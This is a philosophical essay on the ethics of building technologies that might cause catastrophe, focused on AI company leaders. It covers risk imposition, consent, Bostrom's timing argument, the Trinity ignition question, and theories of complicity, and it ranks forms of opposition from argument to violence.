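# Complicity and Legitimate Opposition: How to Judge People Who Build Technologies That May Cause Catastrophe

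## Who is being judged, for what, and with what consequence

Some leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies say that their product could end humanity, and they keep building it. Critics, including some of their own former employees, call this reckless or worse. The leaders answer that the world would be no safer if they stopped. The dispute raises older questions in moral and political philosophy about what people owe to others when they do dangerous work together, how responsibility divides among them, and what outsiders may do to stop them. Here, a catastrophic technology is one that informed people judge to carry a real chance of mass death or human extinction, whether or not they are right. Its builders are everyone whose work advances it, from founders and researchers to investors and suppliers.

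### What the builders have said

People who now lead AI companies have warned publicly about AI's dangers for more than a decade. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". A year later Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* includes both remarks. In 2023 Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The one-sentence statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

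The matter reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. His resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his view that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

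These figures do not all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Altman has called the risk of extinction unacceptable, but when an interviewer suggested 10%, he replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Axios compares the position to that of an aircraft maker whose head of safety gives the next generation of planes a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The comparison is imperfect, since a figure from inside an AI lab can be shorthand for deep uncertainty, whereas airlines have long crash records. It also makes the AI companies look better in one respect,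 because passengers can choose not to fly but the public cannot opt out of the risk from AI.

Altman and Amodei both now want AI development to slow down, but neither wants it to stop. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that in November 2026 Altman asked for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. His statement accompanied an OpenAI post that called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build would deprive humanity of cures and growth, or simply leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on how the builders go about the work, so it is a mistake to treat it as a throw of dice with fixed odds. In *An Alien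 Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. He also thinks that no lab can responsibly go on at full speed for much longer.

The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the critics' charge most plainly. Olson (2026) argues more narrowly in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt his company's most advanced research, above all the work on AI that can create its own successors. She cites as precedents the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and the United Arab Emirates' agreement to forgo uranium enrichment.

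Other critics do not believe the warnings and see them as a way to raise company valuations and attract rules that suit the largest firms. Coxon denies this and says that executives who speak soberly to the press express the same fear in private. If the sceptics are right, the charge against the leaders would be that they frightened millions of people for money, rather than that they knowingly gambled with lives.

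### Why the problem is wider than AI

Olson's precedents come from biology and nuclear energy, but the same questions arise wherever many people each contribute a little to something that could kill on a vast scale. These cases differ in morally important ways. Nuclear weapons are made to destroy or to threaten destruction, and a government must decide to use them. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens mostly hope to prevent disease, so the fear is of an accident, a theft or a misuse of their results. Fossil fuels are already causing harm through billions of ordinary acts of consumption, though few people expect that harm to cause human extinction. AI companies sell products that people already find useful, while the worst dangers come from systems that nobody has built yet.

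In all these cases most of the people at risk had no say. Some builders of AI make the nuclear comparison themselves. Altman has likened the pursuit of superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the same comparison and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

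### Three questions that people run together

It is a short step from "this could kill everyone" to "these people are villains", and another short step to "so anything is allowed against them". Each step skips a question. There are three to keep apart:

- Is the work wrong?
- How much of the wrong belongs to each person who takes part in it?
- What may others do about it?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The work may be wrong even if many of the people doing it bear little responsibility, perhaps because their employer misled them about its purpose. A person may be fully responsible for a wrong, yet outsiders may be justified only in telling her so. It can also be right to stop work when nobody has acted wrongly in doing it. If surveyors find an unexploded bomb under a building site, the city may clear the site even though the contractor has done nothing wrong.

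Someone who objects to "the work" might object to developing advanced AI at all, to the speed of development, to a single decision about a single model, or to a company's political activity. Platformer reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill to set safety standards for AI companies and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act, although Altman says that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. A reader who thinks it permissible to build advanced AI can still condemn that lobbying. Olson makes a different charge. She accuses Amodei of failing to act on his own stated belief, and that accusation could hold even if the belief were false and the work harmless.

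### Blame, desert, complicity and liability

To blame someone is to hold their wrongdoing against them. A person is blameworthy if she did wrong without an adequate excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that was not her own fault. The leaders' statements matter most in ruling out the excuse of ignorance, since a founder who has publicly put the risk of extinction at one in ten cannot later claim he was unaware of it. The statements are weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because the speakers may be mistaken.

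Desert is what a person ought to get because of what she has done, whether or not anyone gains by it. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong through one's part in what others do. A lookout, for example, shares responsibility for a burglary without entering the house, though philosophers disagree about whether that is because she helped to cause it or because she meant to play her part. A person is liable to defensive harm if she has lost, through her own conduct, the right not to be harmed when that harm is needed to avert a threat. Unlike desert, liability depends on a danger that someone can still prevent.

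A man drives home drunk through a village, hits nobody and goes to bed. He is blameworthy because he knowingly risked other people's lives for his own convenience, and he may well deserve a fine and the loss of his licence. A friend who kept filling his glass, knowing that he would drive, is complicit. The next morning, a neighbour who saw the car swerve across the pavement may rebuke the driver, refuse to let her children ride with him and report him to the police. But it would be wrong for her to break his arm, because the danger has passed and injuring him would prevent nothing.

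In a second version that differs in one fact, she meets him the night before, at the door of the car, with the keys in his hand. If he will not listen, she may wrestle the keys from him, even if that bruises his wrist. He is liable to that much harm and no more, because a bruised wrist is enough to stop him. He is reckless in the same way in both versions, but in the second she can avert a threat, and harming him is necessary to avert it.

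A "legitimate target" is someone against whom a particular form of opposition is justified, so the phrase means little until the speaker names the form. In the morning the driver is a legitimate target for reproach and for a report to the police, but not for any kind of force. Platformer made the same distinction after an attack on Altman's home in 2026. It held his decade of warnings and his company's lobbying against him but denied that he deserved to be attacked.

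### Forms of opposition, from the mildest to the gravest

1. Argument: giving the builders, or the public, reasons to change course. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies did this in 2026, when they signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.
2. Criticism of named decisions. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The new pledge, he wrote, amounted to slowing down to 85.
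3. Refusal to work or invest. Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race to build systems that people may be unable to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).
4. Shunning: withholding friendship, invitations or professional courtesy from people because of the work they do. It often goes with stigma, which is public moral condemnation that lowers the standing of a person or an occupation.
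5. Lawful protest, such as marches and pickets.
6. Civil disobedience: breaking a law openly and without violence in order to change a law or a policy, usually with a readiness to accept the penalty.
7. Damage to property.
8. Violence against people.

The order is rough, since a junior researcher whose friends all drop her may suffer more than a founder does from a march past his office. But it broadly follows how far each form of opposition infringes the rights people normally have. Assault, for example, violates a strong right, while a counter-argument violates none.

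Lawful enforcement by the state does not belong on this list, even though it can end in seizures and arrests. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. If Congress passed one, elected legislators would have made a public rule in advance, the rule would apply equally to every company, and a company accused of breaking it could defend itself in court. A private person who wrecks a data centre makes the rule, decides who has broken it and carries out the punishment himself. One can therefore consistently support a ban enforced by the police and oppose sabotage. A ban could still be unjust or foolish. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, objects to a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". That is a reason to doubt that a ban would be wise, but it does not affect the government's authority to impose one.

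Each step down the list needs its own justification, because the opponent has more to establish. To argue, she needs only to be honest. To criticise a decision, she must have the facts right. To resign, she need do little more than give notice and honour her contract, since she owes no company her labour. Shunning someone means judging that person, so she must know something about what they do and why. Protest can burden bystanders, and civil disobedience breaks a rule that other people keep. Property damage and violence, if anything could justify them, would also have to be necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would work, and proportionate, meaning that the harm done is not excessive for the harm averted. Reasons that justify resigning are not enough to justify sabotage. The size of the feared catastrophe is not enough either, since it is not evidence that a particular act would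 reduce the danger.

### Six people at one company

An imaginary case makes it easier to compare roles without passing sentence on real people. Larkfield is a company that trains advanced AI models and sells access to them. Six people have some connection with it:

- The founder decides how fast Larkfield moves, and tells interviewers that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction.
- A researcher makes the models more capable. Her latest training method took months off the schedule, though several applicants for her job could probably have found it within the year.
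- A safety researcher joined in order to lower the risk. He tests each model for dangerous behaviour, and customers buy partly because he has tested it.
- An investor put in money early and sits on the board, where she has never asked about the risk.
- An engineer works for another firm, which designs chips. Larkfield buys a tenth of them, and hospitals and weather services buy many of the rest.
- A cook makes lunch in Larkfield's canteen. He has read the founder's interviews, and he could earn the same wage at the hotel across the road.

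The cook might not count as a builder, since it is unclear that making lunch advances the technology. Whether Larkfield's work is wrong may have a single answer, but each of the six people's share in it has to be judged separately. What others may do about them raises forty-eight questions, because each of the eight forms of opposition could be right against one person and wrong against another. Many of these are easy to answer. For example, anyone may argue with the founder, and nobody may assault the cook. It is harder to say whether an old friend should stop inviting the safety researcher to dinner, or whether the engineer should resign over chips that mostly go to somebody else.

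## Whether building a technology that might cause catastrophe wrongs anyone

People can be complicit in an act only if it wrongs someone. If Larkfield's founder is morally permitted to run a one-in-ten risk of human extinction, then his researcher, investor and cook have no wrong to share in. His critics usually say that he is gambling with other people's lives. His defenders may answer that the gamble is a good one, since people are already dying and advanced AI might save them, or that builders like him sincerely and reasonably think the risk is small.

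### Risk without harm

A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) starts from this case. The gunman has hurt nobody, yet a bystander could have used force to stop him, a court could punish him, and his enjoyment, however great, would not justify what he did. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right, so many philosophers conclude that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Some go further and count the risk itself as a harm, because it sets back the sleeper's interests or reduces his autonomy. On either view, a company that risks everyone's lives wrongs people even if no catastrophe follows.

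The difficulty is that almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. A driver on her way to work may kill a pedestrian. Even making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of driving against people who oppose advanced AI on the grounds of rights. He says that once they argue about how large a risk is too large, they have accepted that consequences settle the matter.

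Smith describes two cases that cause trouble for the obvious repair, which is to say that the right covers only risks above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the gunman picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk is now below the threshold, but it is still wrong for him to pull the trigger. In the second case, which comes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump poison either in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lay between those two figures, using the pond would violate the right and using the river would not, although the river poison has a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody.

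McCarthy therefore drops the threshold. He holds that every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement, just as a dying man may take a drug that belongs to someone else. Rights look weak, though, if a wish for toast can outweigh them. McCarthy answers that the gunman intends to impose a risk and the toast-maker does not. Smith replies with the case of a man who plays the 100,000-revolver game only because somebody has promised him toast for it. This man is indifferent to the risk rather than intending it, yet he is hardly any better than the gunman. Smith proposes asking how normal the bad outcome would be, as well as how probable. If a loaded revolver fires, that needs no special explanation, however many empty ones lay beside it. If making toast kills a neighbour, something has gone wrong, such as a fault in the toaster and a dead smoke alarm.

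These theories disagree about tiny risks but agree about large ones, and some builders give very large figures. A 10% chance of killing everyone is above every threshold proposed for a right of this kind, and only an extraordinary reason could justify imposing it. The risk also looks bad on Smith's test, because a disaster would hardly need a special explanation if nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Evan Hubinger says of his own company.

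The comparison with driving also does little to defend the builders. The chance that a sober driver kills someone on a given trip is well under one in a million. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, under rules that the public makes, and nearly everyone gains from the roads. Decker is right that numbers matter to a defender of rights, but someone can accept overriding a right to save a life without accepting it for a small profit.

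### Consent, and the problem of asking everyone

Consent could remove the wrong, as it does when a patient agrees to an operation. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers should refuse, but the driver at least asks them, whereas Häggström says AI companies have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking.

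It is hard to say what asking eight billion people for consent would involve. Giving each person a veto would let a single refusal stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering works in history. If nobody has a veto, those who refuse bear the risk anyway. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks such an arrangement should not be called informed consent. Häggström settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's people.

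Majority approval is weaker than a patient's signed consent, since it binds people who voted no. But democracies already decide about nuclear power and speed limits this way, and it gives opponents a chance to be heard and to win next time. A vote in one country would not cover people elsewhere, who face the same danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 making a similar demand. They want superintelligence prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

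### The case that delay costs lives too

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that we should count these deaths when weighing the risks of building superintelligence, because it might cure the diseases that cause them, as well as ageing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make extinction risk a serious subject, now rejects the comparison with Russian roulette in favour of one with heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but without it she will soon die anyway.

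The simplest version of the argument compares the expected deaths from building AI with the deaths from delaying it. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Ordinary causes kill that many people in less than sixteen months. If removing the 1% risk took two years, and AI would have prevented every death in that time, the delay would result in 124 million deaths to avoid an expected 80 million. At a 10% risk, the expected deaths rise to 800 million, or nearly thirteen years of deaths from ordinary causes, and at 25% they rise to 2 billion, or 32 years.

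Much depends on the second "if". If AI prevents only one death in ten, a 1% risk would be as bad as thirteen years of delay. Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses, because extinction would kill children, while most ordinary deaths come late in life. Suppose the average victim of extinction loses forty years and a person AI saves from an ordinary death gains ten. A 1% risk then means an expected loss of 3.2 billion years of life, about as much as five years of delay.

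Bostrom reaches far more dramatic results because he expects more from success. He assumes that people now have forty years left on average, and that rejuvenation would give them 1,400. That is how long the average person would live if everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching at once, with a probability *x* of killing everybody, then raises life expectancy if

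(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. It is the point at which the gamble stops lengthening the average life, and it depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only twenty years, the break-even risk would be one in three. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* foresee a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI advances rapidly. Ten extra years would put the break-even risk at 20%.

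Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also models a delay, during which safety research lowers the risk while people go on dying. He sets the yearly chance of death before the launch at 2.5%. Waiting is then worthwhile only while the risk of catastrophe is falling by at least a little over two percentage points a year. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about nineteen months, by which time the risk is 3.4%. For a starting risk of 1%, it gives no delay.

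However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. That is over three times Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The true rate is just under 0.8%. Using that rate in the same formula more than doubles the best delay in the 10% example, to a little over three years.

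Under Bostrom's refinements, people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should usually wait longer, while those who expect a much better life afterwards should wait less. Many versions favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years once researchers have a finished system to test. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to covert programmes or creating oppressive enforcement.

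### What the death toll leaves out

In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", only that it is worth working out. Häggström also counts future generations, using a conservative estimate from Bostrom's earlier work that 10<sup>16</sup> people are still to come. A 1% risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, more than a million years' worth of deaths at the present rate.

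Even so, concern for future people does not favour endless delay, since a pandemic or a war could end humanity while the builders wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of deploying AGI against these background dangers. In the model, delay is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work adds more to humanity's chances of survival than a year of other threats takes away. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Decker thinks future people should not count at all, because those who never exist lose nothing. Häggström does count them but thinks the argument doesn't need them, because the danger to everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

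The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for herself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone because the average person stands to gain. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an early launch and that those who are young and comfortable should prefer a later one. He also accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Decker believes everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, while Häggström expects the average person to find the offer insane. Neither gives survey evidence, and their disagreement is a reason to ask people before acting for them.

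Adding up deaths also treats killing people the same as failing to save them. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients, even though fewer people would die. An AI catastrophe would kill people through something the builders made, whereas people who die during a delay die of diseases that the people who urged caution did not cause. A strict consequentialist will deny that this difference matters in itself, but anyone who accepts that it does needs a much larger benefit to justify building the technology than a count of deaths would require.

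Finally, a calculation of benefits and risks cannot settle who has the right to act on it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that a small group should not gamble with civilisation based on a moral theory that most people reject. It warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. The essay offers little evidence of how common such people are beyond one researcher's estimate that a tenth of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. But its point about authority also applies to calculations that are more favourable to humans. Bostrom's argument gives a legislature a serious reason to allow the work, and it refutes the view that stopping has no downside. It does not entitle a company to make the choice for everyone, and Bostrom draws no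 policy conclusion from it.

### Whether the builders are honestly mistaken

Some builders think the danger is so remote that the debate is irrelevant. If they are wrong but have good reasons for their belief, they do not seem blameworthy. That would excuse them, but it would not make their work harmless or right, and someone who helped them while knowing the danger was not remote could still be complicit.

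Informed estimates of the risk from AI leave much room for disagreement. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, they gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that public event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5%, probably largely because of who chooses to attend such events. Other wordings of the researchers' question produced similar medians, including one of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

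A newer panel estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, a threshold far short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put that chance at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median estimate from 241 models. Since these models learned from what people have written, their estimates add little independent evidence.

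Half of the surveyed researchers answered 5% or less, so a builder who says 1% is not on the fringe. But 1% does not excuse her, because it is the risk that the taxi passengers should refuse and it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. For an honest mistake to excuse her, she must reasonably believe that the risk is far smaller than 1%, and such confidence is hard to justify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk from power-seeking AI is large or that there is none. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that many people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue machine implausible, and that they overlook the power the technology would give to anyone who wanted to do harm.

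Sincerely believing that a technology is safe is not enough either. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe, convinces himself that it is, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and Clifford held him guilty of their deaths. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief. Builders who could look into a danger but don't are in the same position. Häggström argues that the burden of proof is on AI developers to show that the risk is small before a release. He notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in its technical report that the model was probably unable to replicate itself and gather resources. OpenAI added in the same report that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

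### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

Scientists had faced this kind of question before. In 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Emil Konopinski and others did better calculations, and the first test went ahead in July 1945 without the public knowing about the question.

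Writers often say that Compton set a limit of three in a million, a figure that comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would proceed only if the chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate met this condition. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. That looks like a slip, because the physicist H. C. Dudley, who revived the story in 1975, also took "three parts in a million" from Buck. Bethe replied to Dudley that there had never been such a probability because ignition was "simply impossible", as quoted in Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

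So the threshold rests on one writer's account of what Compton told her fourteen years after the test. The physicists' own report works with energy rather than probability. According to Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan includes, it compares the energy that fusion would release with the energy that would escape. The energy escaping was always greater, by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst temperature, and no planned weapon could come near that temperature. Three in a million is best read as a risk that Compton later said he would have accepted. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

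The physicists may have wronged people even though ignition was impossible. The gunman's revolver could not have fired either once the cylinder had stopped on an empty chamber, yet he still wronged someone. But the gunman had no idea where the bullet was, whereas Bethe had calculations that showed a wide margin of safety, so Bethe did not gamble with the world. Compton may have, if he thought there was a real chance of disaster and let the test go ahead. Bethe said that Compton had not seen the calculations and that the question still troubled him years later.

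It is unclear how much doubt remained in 1945. Häggström points out that the last sentence of the physicists' report calls further work "highly desirable", and says that the test went ahead anyway. But the report dates from 1946, so it is only indirect evidence of what the physicists thought a year earlier. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later played down the worry. Teller had another group redo the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that a runaway reaction would need an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one and a bomb of 200 million megatons.

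AI builders have no comparable body of theory for ruling out disaster, and people in the field propose much looser limits. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, more than six thousand times Compton's figure. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, human extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

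Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is even higher, but it covers AI development worldwide rather than his own part in it. Still, a builder who gives such a figure cannot claim that he didn't know about the risk, so he has to defend taking it or argue that others would take it without him.

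## How one person shares in a wrong that many commit

Suppose Larkfield's founder does wrong by training ever more capable models, and others help him do it. In philosophy and law, the principal is the person or group that commits the main wrong, and accomplices are those who share in it by helping. The burglars' lookout is an accomplice whether we judge her by her intention to take part or by the help she gives. Larkfield's safety researcher and cook are harder cases, because the researcher means well but helps to sell the product, and the cook contributes only by making lunch.

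### Three wounds and one death

Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, imagines three attackers who plan a murder and stab their victim once each. In one version, it takes all three wounds to kill him, so each attacker can truthfully say that her own blow was not fatal. In another, every wound is fatal by itself, so each can say that he would have died without her blow. In a third, any two wounds are enough, so no single wound is necessary or sufficient. Charging each attacker only with assault would leave out the death, while charging each with a separate murder would count three murders when only one person died.

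Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more contributes to it than is needed to produce it. Much of the work on a large technology contributes to outcomes of this kind. If one engineer stays home, the new model still arrives, perhaps a day late. If people were responsible only for the difference they each make alone, a project with thousands of staff could kill a great many people without anyone being responsible.

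### Answering for what one takes part in

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicitous Accountability* (2010; book first published in 2000) that intentional participation is enough to make a person accountable for a wrong that many commit. His central idea is the participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Under his Complicity Principle, as Lawson quotes it, a person who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do or a harm that they cause is accountable for what they all do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

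Kutz's simplest example is a picnic for which one friend buys the cheese and the other buys the wine. Both are authors of the whole picnic because each shopped in order to have it, and this would be true even if nobody ate the cheese.

Kutz's gravest example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which some 8,000 airmen took part. He considers the raids inhumane and militarily worthless, though others dispute this. So many aircraft dropped so many bombs that no airman made a difference to the firestorm or had control over it. Yet each took part on purpose, so Kutz holds each of them accountable for the firestorm "in some form". This leaves open how severely anyone should judge them. An online commentary, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests that the airmen owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, while somebody who spent the war at home in Iowa does not.

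The principle alone does not explain why a general is guiltier than a tail gunner, since every airman has the same kind of intention and answers for the same firestorm. Kutz discusses a firm that sells land mines to poor countries at war and employs a sales vice-president, an engineer and a shipping clerk. He places the vice-president at the core of the firm's activity and the others nearer the edge. Lawson finds this image too vague and proposes asking how far each job requires a person to treat the firm's goal as her own. The vice-president may care only about her bonus, but she cannot do her work without trying to get mines sold and used. The clerk can do his while caring only that parcels arrive. On this test he is less responsible than she is, even if he works twelve-hour shifts and she comes in now and then to make a decision. Lawson thinks the amount a person contributes matters only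 when comparing people in the same kind of role.

Lawson also extends the principle to harms that nobody aims at. Kutz leaves out climate change, because motorists do not drive in order to do their part in warming the planet. Lawson thinks a person answers for a collective harm if she knowingly contributes to it, whether or not she shares a goal with the other contributors. He says that a single car's exhaust does no harm, since nearby plants absorb the carbon dioxide. That is doubtful, because the gas mixes into the same air as everyone else's. If each car does add a little warming, motorists are responsible on ordinary causal grounds, and no new principle is needed to explain their responsibility.

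Judging complicity by what people know rather than what they intend matters more for AI, where hardly anyone aims at disaster. It also makes a great many people complicit. Lawson accepts this and says that those in remote roles carry very little blame. Lawson thinks the clerk is almost certainly justified in staying in his job if he has a family to support and few other jobs to choose from.

### Answering for people one has authorised

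Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, agrees with Kutz that a person can be complicit without making a difference, but he explains this complicity by the agreements people make. In his main example, a villain asks the criminals of a city for donations so that he can hire a hitman. Hundreds donate, giving him far more than he needs. One donor's money may go unused, yet that donor seems to share in the murder. According to Bazargan-Forward, the villain has promised to hire the hitman if he gets enough money, and whoever donates on that understanding accepts the promise. The villain then acts partly on the donor's behalf, and the donor is responsible for what the villain foreseeably does to carry out the plan.

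This tie is stronger when both parties think of one as acting for the other, when they have made a firm agreement, and when much is at stake. At Larkfield it fits the investor best. She gave the founder money so that he would build advanced AI, and he spends it partly on her behalf. On this account, she could not excuse herself by showing that other investors had offered him more than he could use. The cook has not authorised anyone to do anything.

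In *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, Blomberg (2024) replies to a later version of the theory. He discusses an assassin who accepts a small fee from one client to kill a politician, forgets about it, and then kills the politician because another client is paying much more. Bazargan-Forward thinks the forgotten client shares responsibility for the killing's purpose, since the assassin did what he had promised that client. Blomberg thinks the client is accountable only for trying to have the politician killed, because his request does not help explain the death. In his view, giving orders or accepting promises extends what a person can cause and does not replace causation. He is less sure about the donors. They seem to share in the hiring of the hitman, and he suspects that either a subtler causal theory or their membership of a group will explain why.

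### Answering only for what one helps to cause

The main rival to Kutz's view is that a person shares in a wrong only by causally contributing to it. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) argues that principals and accomplices both make a difference, and that accomplices make theirs through principals. A woman who lends her tools to a burglar is complicit only if the tools help him. If he leaves them in the van, she has tried to help and failed. That may still be wrong, but it is not complicity in burglary, just as attempted murder is not murder. If he does use them, she is complicit even if he would have got in without them, because the tools can help him without being necessary.

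One advantage of the causal view is that it covers people who help in secret. Bazargan-Forward describes a woman who sees a bank robbery and, because she has a grudge against the bank, distracts the police in a passing car by pretending to need help. She has no agreement with the robbers, who never learn of her, but English and American law treat her as an accomplice, and the causal view explains why.

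It also raises a problem. If a killer causes a death and his helper causes it too, it is unclear what makes one of them the principal and the other an accomplice. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, sets out an argument that would abolish the difference:

1. The killer causes the victim's death.
2. The helper causes the killer to cause it.
3. Anyone who causes a cause also causes its effect, so the helper causes the death.
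4. The helper has therefore committed the same wrong as the killer.
5. So there are no accomplices, only principals.

Gardner points out that step 5 would not follow even if step 4 were true, because someone could commit one wrong as a principal and another as an accomplice. But he thinks the argument already goes wrong at step 3. Anyone who contributes to a cause also contributes to its effect, but causing is only one way of contributing. The killer contributes to the death directly, whereas the helper contributes through what the killer does.

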